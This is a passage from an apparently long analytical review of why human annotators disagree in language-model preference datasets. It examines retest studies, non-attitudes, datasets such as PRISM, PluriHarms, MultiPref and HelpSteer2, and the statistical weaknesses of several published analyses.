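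A longer delay before repeating an item makes annotators less likely to remember their first answer but gives them more time to change their minds. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. They suggest showing the repeats in a different session where possible, with at least 20 other items in between. With 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch most random clicking but not to rank careful annotators. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

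More sessions can help distinguish a change of mind from noise. If a person picks A in four sessions and B in the next four, she has probably changed her mind, whereas someone with no settled view would tend to switch between them irregularly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design, with up to ten sessions over two weeks.

### How often people change their answers

Direct retests of preferences between language model responses are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one, from a study of how people want a model to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) where the original preference had been slight, which leaves 74% (34 of 46) for the rest.

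With so few comparisons, the 68.0% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. The scale also included "about the same", so a participant could fail to repeat her preference without reversing it. The gap between this result and the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF would not give a reliable value for v, because the people, the pairs and the treatment of ties all differ.

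The largest study here is about kidney allocation rather than chatbot responses. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the eight facts about each one. They analysed 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

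On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. For an individual, these rates can be converted to retest agreement, the chance that two answers to the same case match. Someone who gives her usual answer 94% of the time matches herself on 89% of repeats, and someone who gives it 80% of the time matches herself on 68%. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less stable when the facts favoured different patients.

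Annotators can be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This pattern suggests lasting differences in how people judge similarity. The evidence is limited, though, because two random ratings would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and because the annotators rated similarity rather than preference.

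None of these studies reports a retest rate for a major preference dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets lack the repeated or reworded items their analysis needed. PRISM contains some repeats, apparently by accident. PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, has similar prompts but no identical ones, so it has no true retests of safety labels.

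### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have long known that people can answer differently when asked again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues apply his term, non-attitudes, to annotators who rate a response because the task requires a rating.

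A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependants mattered after the interviewer asked for their reasons. An annotator might similarly reward a neutral answer for its balance on one day and mark it down as evasive on another.

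Both kinds of answer lower retest agreement, and v does not distinguish them. An annotator who tosses a coin and one who is torn between two good reasons may each have p = 0.5. The difference matters for training because the torn annotator's answers carry information about what she values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, but they would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight.

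### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in existing data by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They converted the prompts into vectors with a small language model and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of roughly 100.

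| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Quality of a response | Harmfulness of a prompt |
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If those shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed the threshold in either direction, however consistent the annotators are.

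Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs are retests, with identical prompts and responses. In another 70, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, so the annotator may have given different scores because she was rating different answers. The remaining pair had different prompts.

The PRISM figures also conflict. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining 20% would need to differ by about 59 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. Yet the exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues examined differ by only 35 points on average. A robustness check in their appendix uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The mean difference and the median annotator's rate may come from this larger set. Until the discrepancy is explained, the 19.9% figure is weak evidence about how often people contradict themselves.

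A more serious problem with the PluriHarms rate is that it appears to count differences the researchers expected as inconsistencies. The 673 observations come from 100 annotators and seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected people to rate the two prompts differently in four of those pairs. In one pair, for example, one prompt is about how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other is about teenagers aged 14 to 16. In 106 observations on these four pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction, as defined in the paper's appendix. These observations appear to make up about 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies".

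### The 44 exact repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They assigned each case to a category:

| Category | Cases | Mean difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
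| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a claim about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases entered the analysis because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of a small number of known inconsistencies. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can calculate retest agreement or estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM without knowing how many exact repeats received similar scores.

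The categories also depend on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues, who asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They treated large swings on greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they could think of no such preference. All 18 generic exchanges ended up in that category. They take the close match between content and category as support for their taxonomy, but content was one of the criteria for assigning the categories, so some match was inevitable.

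#### The rating screen

Participants may have given some of the repeat ratings on a single occasion. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that participants first rated up to four responses from different models. The model with the highest-rated response then continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its responses at each later turn. If the model produced the same text twice, the copies would have appeared together. This would explain why the reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" has two scores, since that message makes sense only in the middle of a conversation.

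That reply received scores of 100 and 50, and 50 is the middle of the scale. If the slider started at 50, an annotator who rated one copy 100 and ignored the other would seem to disagree with herself by 50 points. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of 50.

Scores might also depend on the other responses on the screen. A plain greeting may get a high score next to a refusal and a lower one next to a warmer greeting. Kirk and colleagues hid the numerical scores to keep participants from anchoring on earlier ones, but participants could still compare the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues do not check whether the repeated responses appeared with the same alternatives each time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

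Even a real shift in an annotator's scores can leave her preference unchanged. Suppose she gives two responses 90 and 70 in one session and 60 and 40 in the next. Both scores have moved by 30 points, twice the threshold, but she still prefers the same response. If she had instead scored them 52 and 48, then 48 and 52, her preference would have reversed without either score counting as inconsistent. Only the reversal affects a reward model trained on choices.

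### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms test whether wording alone changes people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent. Overall, 16.7% of the 281 observations differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm ratings | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
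| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Annotators may not have considered the reactor prompts equivalent. One is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 15-point gap between the averages suggests that many people saw the first as worse and may have had a reason to.

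The security prompts give better evidence of instability, since their average ratings are almost equal but more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points. However, PluriHarms never repeats a prompt with identical wording, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording. Some of these annotators might have changed their rating just as much if they had seen the same prompt again. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues had only 15 participants, about two of whom shifted by 15 points or more on reworded prompts.

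*PluriHarms* (2026) covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States, and the annotators rated prompts rather than responses. Its results are therefore a rough guide to how stable a person's choices between two answers are.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues used neither the exact repeats nor the reworded prompts to find that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They instead grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

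$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about weapons at 100, 80, 50, 30 and 10 because they range from a request for instructions to a history question. The variance of these ratings is 1,064. If all her ratings together have a variance of 1,000, her ratio is about 1, even if she would give the same ratings a month later. A colleague with the same overall variance who rates the five prompts at 100, 100, 90, 100 and 90 has a ratio of about 0.02. Annotators who distinguish between mild and severe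 cases therefore score worse on this measure.

This also complicates the claim that inconsistency is biased. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median, and the correlation between ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive. The correlation could also arise because strict annotators give nearly every prompt on a dangerous theme a high rating, which lowers their ratio and raises their mean.

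To measure the effect on majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the label flipped for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The researchers do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. Seventeen is about 18.6% of 91 prompts, and the combined 28 is about 18.6% of 150. Adding the two counts would mix the effect of removing inconsistent annotators with that of removing consistent ones.

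Prompts close to the 50-point boundary could change label no matter which annotators are removed, so a useful control would be to remove a random half of the annotators and count the flips. Without that control, the 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators can matter, but it is weak evidence that unstable preferences caused the flips.

### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for changing answers is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This reply is only partly convincing, because annotators can pass a few checks and still lose focus during a 70-minute task like PRISM. More than half of the exact repeats with large gaps were greetings or factual exchanges, where annotators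 had little reason to concentrate.

The kidney study gives the reply better support. Keswani and colleagues excluded people who failed any attention check, and the rest still changed their answers, especially in difficult cases. If the changes were only careless mistakes made at a constant rate, they would be about as common in easy cases as in difficult ones.

It is also hard to tell from their data why a person's choices changed. They fitted a model to each person's choices in every session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. For 153 of the 404 people, both the answers to repeated cases and the fitted models were relatively unstable. Another 55 gave unstable answers while their models stayed fairly stable, which would fit temporary variation in their answers while their views stayed the same. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could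 mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify the cause from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

A reward model can include extra parameters for unreliable annotators and difficult items, so a statistician might object that new categories are unnecessary. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that different kinds of unstable answer need different remedies. A developer might drop a non-attitude, reword a question that produces constructed preferences, and fix a confusing interface. The reply is good because a developer cannot tell from a noise parameter which remedy to use. Their other argument, that ordinary noise models handle a bias towards permissive ratings badly, is weaker. It relies on the inconsistency ratio, and a model could represent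 such a bias by giving each annotator a separate baseline.

### Stable answers to a different question

If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", each may have perfect retest agreement. The formula correctly counts their disagreement as lasting, but v does not show that they interpreted "helpful" differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they apply the criteria, and testing whether an item works differently across groups of people. A developer who finds a large v still has to learn what the annotators thought they were judging.

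## Taste, values, interpretation or error

Repeating a question shows whether annotators will keep disagreeing, but not why they disagree. Three annotators who choose the short Ramaphosa answer every time might dislike long answers, object to being lectured, or think that "helpful" means brief. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher has to change the task or ask the annotators something new, and see whether the split changes.

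### Observations for and against each explanation

| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | An annotator favours the same quality, such as brevity, on retest and across unrelated prompts, but accepts the other response as a fair answer | She reverses her choice on retest, or says that nobody should receive the other response |
| Value conflict | She takes the same side on other prompts that raise the same issue, and keeps to it once the prompt and instructions are clear | She switches after learning what the user meant, or finds both responses acceptable |
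| Difference of interpretation | The split shrinks when the researcher states what the user wanted or what "helpful" means | The split survives the clarification |
| Label noise | Her choice does not recur, fits no pattern in her other labels, or she withdraws it after seeing a correction | She repeats the choice and defends it after seeing the correction |

Testing whether a clearer prompt reduces disagreement requires a comparison group. Suppose 30% of annotators choose the short answer, and a month later the researcher shows all the annotators the pair again. Half see the original wording, and the other half also learn that the user wants background for a school essay. If the short answer still gets 30% of the votes in the first group but only 10% in the second, different readings of the prompt account for about two-thirds of the dissent. Without the first group, the researcher couldn't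 rule out that people had changed their minds.

The clarification must also describe the task without dictating the answer. An instruction to prefer longer responses would remove the dissent too, but only because annotators who like short ones would follow it without changing their preference.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that finer rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, and that the same text can be ambiguous under one version of a task and clear under another. A researcher who rewrites the guidelines and changes the scale at the same time can't tell which change reduced the disagreement.

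### A refusal that fits two explanations

In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks what concepts the model would put into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response refuses, while the other calls the question fascinating and starts to discuss the politics and psychology involved. Suppose seven annotators prefer the response that engages and three prefer the refusal.

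If the three annotators think an assistant should avoid this theme even in fiction, the disagreement would be about values. If they would gladly help a real game designer but believed the game was a pretext, it would be about interpretation.

Both explanations predict that the three will choose the refusal again on retest. Both also predict that they will prefer refusals on similar prompts, because someone who suspects one fictional framing will probably suspect others. Clarifying the prompt is more informative. If the researcher adds that the user works at a games studio and wants ideas for a story, and two of the three switch, those two disagreed mostly because they had read the request differently.

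The third annotator might reply that an assistant cannot check such a claim and should refuse anyway. Her objection began as a doubt about what the user meant, but now rests on a view about how far an assistant should trust people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about guidelines. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting it for educational purposes is a violation, and clarifying the rule often requires a value judgment. If annotators agree afterwards, they may only be following the new rule.

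### The ten causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what people disagree about in preference data. They read 100 randomly chosen contested pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the categories consistently.

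| Class | Cause | Example of the difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A list or a set of headings | 20% | 32% |
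| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to discuss physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | The video game | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
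| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | Two answers that name unsuitable algorithms | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2, so a contested pair has about 1.6 causes on average. Some of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. Two of the refusal categories are based on the reason for refusing and the other two on what the annotator had to compare, so a pair can easily belong to one of each.

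The three researchers agreed moderately on the causes. When two labels counted as a match only if they listed exactly the same causes, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with a distance that gives partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. If identical lists would occur by chance 10% of the time, a kappa of 0.59 means that two researchers gave the same list for about 63% of pairs.

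The small samples also limit the comparison between datasets. A figure of 38% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 7 with 50, so the six-point difference in verbosity could easily be due to chance.

The difference in refusals is much too large for that, but it probably reflects the prompts rather than the annotators. MultiPref includes provocative prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which naturally lead to pairs in which both responses refuse. Such pairs make up 20% of MultiPref's contested pairs, or about 8% of the whole dataset. Adding more provocative prompts would probably raise this figure even if the annotators' values stayed the same.

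#### What the text of a pair cannot show

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts, responses and votes, without asking the annotators. If everyone preferred the longer answer about necklaces but one person clicked the wrong button, a reader looking for a cause would see the 300-word difference but not the misclick, and might well attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

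The taxonomy's error class does not solve this, because it covers errors in the responses. In the example from HelpSteer2, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes. Annotators who did not know this may have guessed, and those who did may have disagreed about which answer was less misleading.

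Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors, and that response style or the reading of an underspecified prompt influences more than 75% of them. Xu and colleagues infer that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. This does not follow, because an annotator can also vote carelessly on a pair whose responses differ in style. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from legitimate variation is a practical challenge.

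A useful check would be to apply the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, so verbosity might be a plausible "cause" for 38% of those pairs too. If the rate were, say, 15%, the evidence that verbosity causes disagreement would be much stronger.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of Arabic responses, examined the 50 prompt-response pairs with the most widely spread ratings for cultural appropriateness and found seven recurring causes, including annotator error. One response answered a question about the right age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, and its three annotators rated it 1, 1 and 5. The study attributes this spread to annotator error, but only the annotator who gave the 5 could say whether she misread the scale or held a minority view.

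Selecting examples with the widest spread of ratings also favours mistakes. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 1 and 5 have a larger standard deviation than ratings of 1, 3 and 5, so this selection tends to find one annotator at one end of the scale and two at the other. A single slip would produce the same pattern. The annotation times did not help in this case, because none were implausibly short.

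### Features that predict choices

A researcher can let a program find the differences between responses instead of choosing the categories in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues did this for seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), using a sparse autoencoder. This small neural network rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a fixed set, which makes each feature easier to inspect.

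The researchers first convert each response in a pair into a vector that represents its meaning, subtract one vector from the other, and train the autoencoder on these differences. For each dataset, the autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs on which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it also predicts where the feature occurs in other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

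The features capture a good part of what predicts people's choices, with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that could use the full text. However, the researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so their method provides little evidence about factual errors. The features also correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

#### Opposite preferences in different datasets

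On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues also had a language model label the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. People on LMArena strongly preferred an informal tone, while those in PRISM disliked it more than any of the other features.

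The contrast over refusals may reflect the two groups' different tasks rather than a conflict between their values. Anthropic asked the HH-RLHF annotators to judge some of the pairs by harmlessness, while LMArena users vote on answers to their own prompts. People who write harmful prompts probably want answers to them. The same person might vote against refusals as a user and for them as a paid annotator told to avoid harm. Testing this would require both groups to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

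*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly people's choices favour particular traits and found broadly similar results for MultiPref, PRISM and general data from LMArena. People favoured more verbose responses in all three, with strengths of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16 on a scale where a negative number would mean that they avoided the trait. Politeness was an exception, at 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM but only 0.01 on LMArena. People can still disagree often about length even when they favour longer answers on average, because a sizeable minority can prefer the short answer every time.

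In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, and annotators seem to have rejected them for digressing. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The feature alone wrongly suggests hostility to environmentalism, but 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could wrongly learn to avoid the subject even when it matters.

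The researchers also reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the result chose the safe response in 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the votes makes sense for a developer who wants a safer model, but it takes a side in what may be a value conflict. The result does not show that the votes were mistakes, because nobody asked the users whether they would withdraw them.

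#### Preferences that vary between annotators

The Community Alignment dataset records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect of each feature for each person. Annotators differed most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. The standard deviation of this effect across annotators was 0.42 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

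This is the best available evidence for taste as a cause of disagreement over language model responses. The preference recurs across one person's labels on different prompts, and it concerns formatting, where few people would call the other choice wrong. Estimating an annotator's preference about paragraphs from 16 of her conversations also improved the model's predictions of her remaining choices, by up to 1.1% in AUROC. The gain is statistically significant but small, so this one taste explains only a little of what people choose. Someone who clicks on the tidier response without reading would also show a stable preference for lists, so a retest or an attention check would still be useful.

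Some annotators had written down why they preferred a response. A language model rated 60.4% of 5,000 explanations as matching at least one feature active on the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore have some connection to the reasons people give, although the 33.3% baseline suggests that many explanations would match by chance.

Oesterling and colleagues apply a similar idea to safety labels. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, then use these concepts to fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. In one version, the model labels a text unsafe if any of the annotator's apparent rules applies. When the annotators were language models, the fitted models predicted the label correctly more than 80% of the time. They can show, for instance, that an annotator reacts to the user's question when the instructions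 were to judge only the answer.

The approach is less able to separate values from interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues treat systematic differences between demographic groups as evidence of different values, and use differences in how annotators apply the instructions to find unclear rules. But members of the same group can share a reading of an unclear rule or hold opposite values. Since demographic labels explain only a small part of the disagreement in safety ratings, most value conflicts could easily occur within groups.

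### Preferred answers and acceptable answers

An annotator who is forced to choose between two responses must reject one, even if both are acceptable to them. *Hidden Consensus* instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, and why. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70%), the participant accepted more than one response.

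If two annotators choose different answers but each accepts the other's, they probably differ in taste. If each rejects the other's answer, a value conflict or a difference of interpretation is more likely, and the annotators' written reasons can help distinguish the two. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia. A more precise question would remove most of that disagreement.

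The paper's headline result is weaker. At least two of the three participants accepted more than one response for 79% of the prompts, which the paper presents as a consensus that picking a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, two or more responses would win a majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore shows little more than that participants accepted most responses.

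The participants also did not say which response they liked best, so the study cannot show how often people with different favourites would accept each other's choice. The prompts came from controversial topics in Malaysian online discussions, so the results may not carry over to everyday requests. Researchers could make the missing comparison by asking annotators for both a preference and an acceptability judgment on the contested pairs in MultiPref.

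Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a simple choice between acceptable and unacceptable for greetings and other generic replies, where a fine scale leads people to report differences they do not care about. This would prevent some label noise from looking like differences in taste.

### Three psychiatrists

Professional training might reduce disagreement, at least by ruling out careless readings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented mental health messages. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

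The raters' agreement was poor. The study measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Across all factors together it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and measurement error.

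Interviews afterwards suggested that the three experts used different professional frameworks. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly generous to responses that avoided direct harm. Expert B asked whether the person would feel encouraged to seek help, so a safe but cold response could still fail. Expert C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest ratings overall.

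The clearest case is the boundaries factor, on which Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In the interview, C explained that a response had to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high grade. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues call this a value disagreement about the proper role of AI. That is plausible, but the two experts may also have read the scale differently, since C apparently thought the factor was meant to measure whether the response included an explicit disclaimer. It would help to ask separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it should say so. If A and C agreed on the first question and differed on the second, the case for a value conflict would be strong.

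C gave 92% of all the responses a 2 for boundaries, so C's rating barely depended on A's. When A gave a response a 4, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, which Jafari and colleagues present as evidence of different standards. That is only slightly above C's overall rate, so it shows that C was strict but gives little evidence about whether the two experts would rank the responses differently.

In preference data, a constant difference in strictness between annotators disappears because each annotator compares two responses. If we turned C's ratings for boundaries into preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's, 85% of all possible pairs would be ties. The low agreement between the experts' ratings therefore does not imply that a similarly large share of pairs would be contested.

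The study's argument that C had a single coherent outlook also relies on C giving the highest scores on the two harm factors, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as seeing the most harm. But elsewhere they say that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw the least harm. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people's explanations of their own decisions are not always accurate. Each expert rated each response only once, so the study cannot separate lasting differences from passing variation.

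The study is still good evidence that trained people can disagree for reasons they can explain and defend. But it had only three raters, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists, let alone ordinary annotators.

### Annotators who review their own labels

The most direct test for error is to ask annotators whether they still stand by their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it.

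Annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%) and rejected or were unsure about the rest. One annotator had written that a text about the Jesuits in Asia supported a claim that it actually contradicted, and rejected the explanation on seeing it again.

The review removed some of the disagreement, but most of it remained. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only explanations upheld by the people who wrote them. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. If perfect agreement would give one label per item, the review eliminated roughly a third of the excess.

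Alpha rose further, to 0.69, when the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. This filter is less reliable for finding errors because it removes any view that most of the group rejects, even one that its holder firmly believes.

Even the original annotators' review is an imperfect test for mistakes. They read their colleagues' explanations alongside their own, so some may have been persuaded by a better argument. An annotator who misunderstood the task the same way both times would also fail to correct her error.

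The results do not transfer directly to preference data. The 500 items came from a set of examples chosen because people had disagreed about them, and language inference has stricter rules than choosing between two helpful answers. The annotators were mostly master's students in computational linguistics, who probably took more care than typical crowdworkers do.

Still, the 11% is a concern, because mistakes at a similar rate would be enough to split the votes on nearly as many pairs as are contested in MultiPref. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' procedure would work for preference pairs with few changes. Annotators would write a short reason for each choice and, a month later, judge whether the reason supported the choice.

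### How much can be assigned to each explanation

Published counts of causes exist only for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and they show what a contested pair appears to be about, not why each annotator voted as they did. The table matches Zhang and colleagues' categories to the four explanations. Because the categories overlap, the figure for taste is that of the largest style category, which is a lower bound for the whole class. The figures for the two refusal categories can be added, because a pair cannot both compare two refusals and compare a refusal with a compliant answer.

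| Explanation | What the text shows | MultiPref, share of contested pairs | HelpSteer2, share of contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | A difference in style | At least 38% | At least 44% |
| Value conflict | A refusal | At least 25% | At least 4% |
| Difference of interpretation | An underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Label noise | No visible sign; faulty responses may lead people to guess | Unknown; 14% have faulty responses | Unknown; 24% have faulty responses |

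If every contested pair has at least one cause, an average of 1.6 causes per pair means that at least about 38% of these pairs in each dataset have only one. For those, the text is enough to assign a cause provisionally, most often taste. For the rest, up to about 62%, the text may suggest several causes without showing which one decided the votes.

Even the provisional assignments could be wrong. An annotator may prefer a long answer because she likes detail or because she thinks the guidelines ask for it, and a preference between two refusals may concern their tone. Nobody has published a retest, a clarification experiment or a review by the original annotators for the contested pairs in either dataset, so none of these pairs has an established cause by the stricter criteria. Some explanations are still more likely than others. Style is the best candidate for the largest share in HelpSteer2,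 and refusals are a strong second candidate in MultiPref.

For the other datasets, even provisional percentages would be guesswork:

- In Community Alignment, some of the disagreement is very probably taste, since preferences for paragraphs or lists persist across a person's labels. The estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs is a share of people, and does not say what share of split votes formatting explains.
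- HelpSteer3 has several votes per pair, but Zhang and colleagues' counts do not cover it, and its different prompts and annotators make it risky to borrow their figures.
- HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena usually have one judgment per response or pair, so there are hardly any split votes to explain. The opposite attitudes to refusals in HH-RLHF and LMArena could come from values, instructions or the choice of prompts, and the data cannot divide the difference between them.
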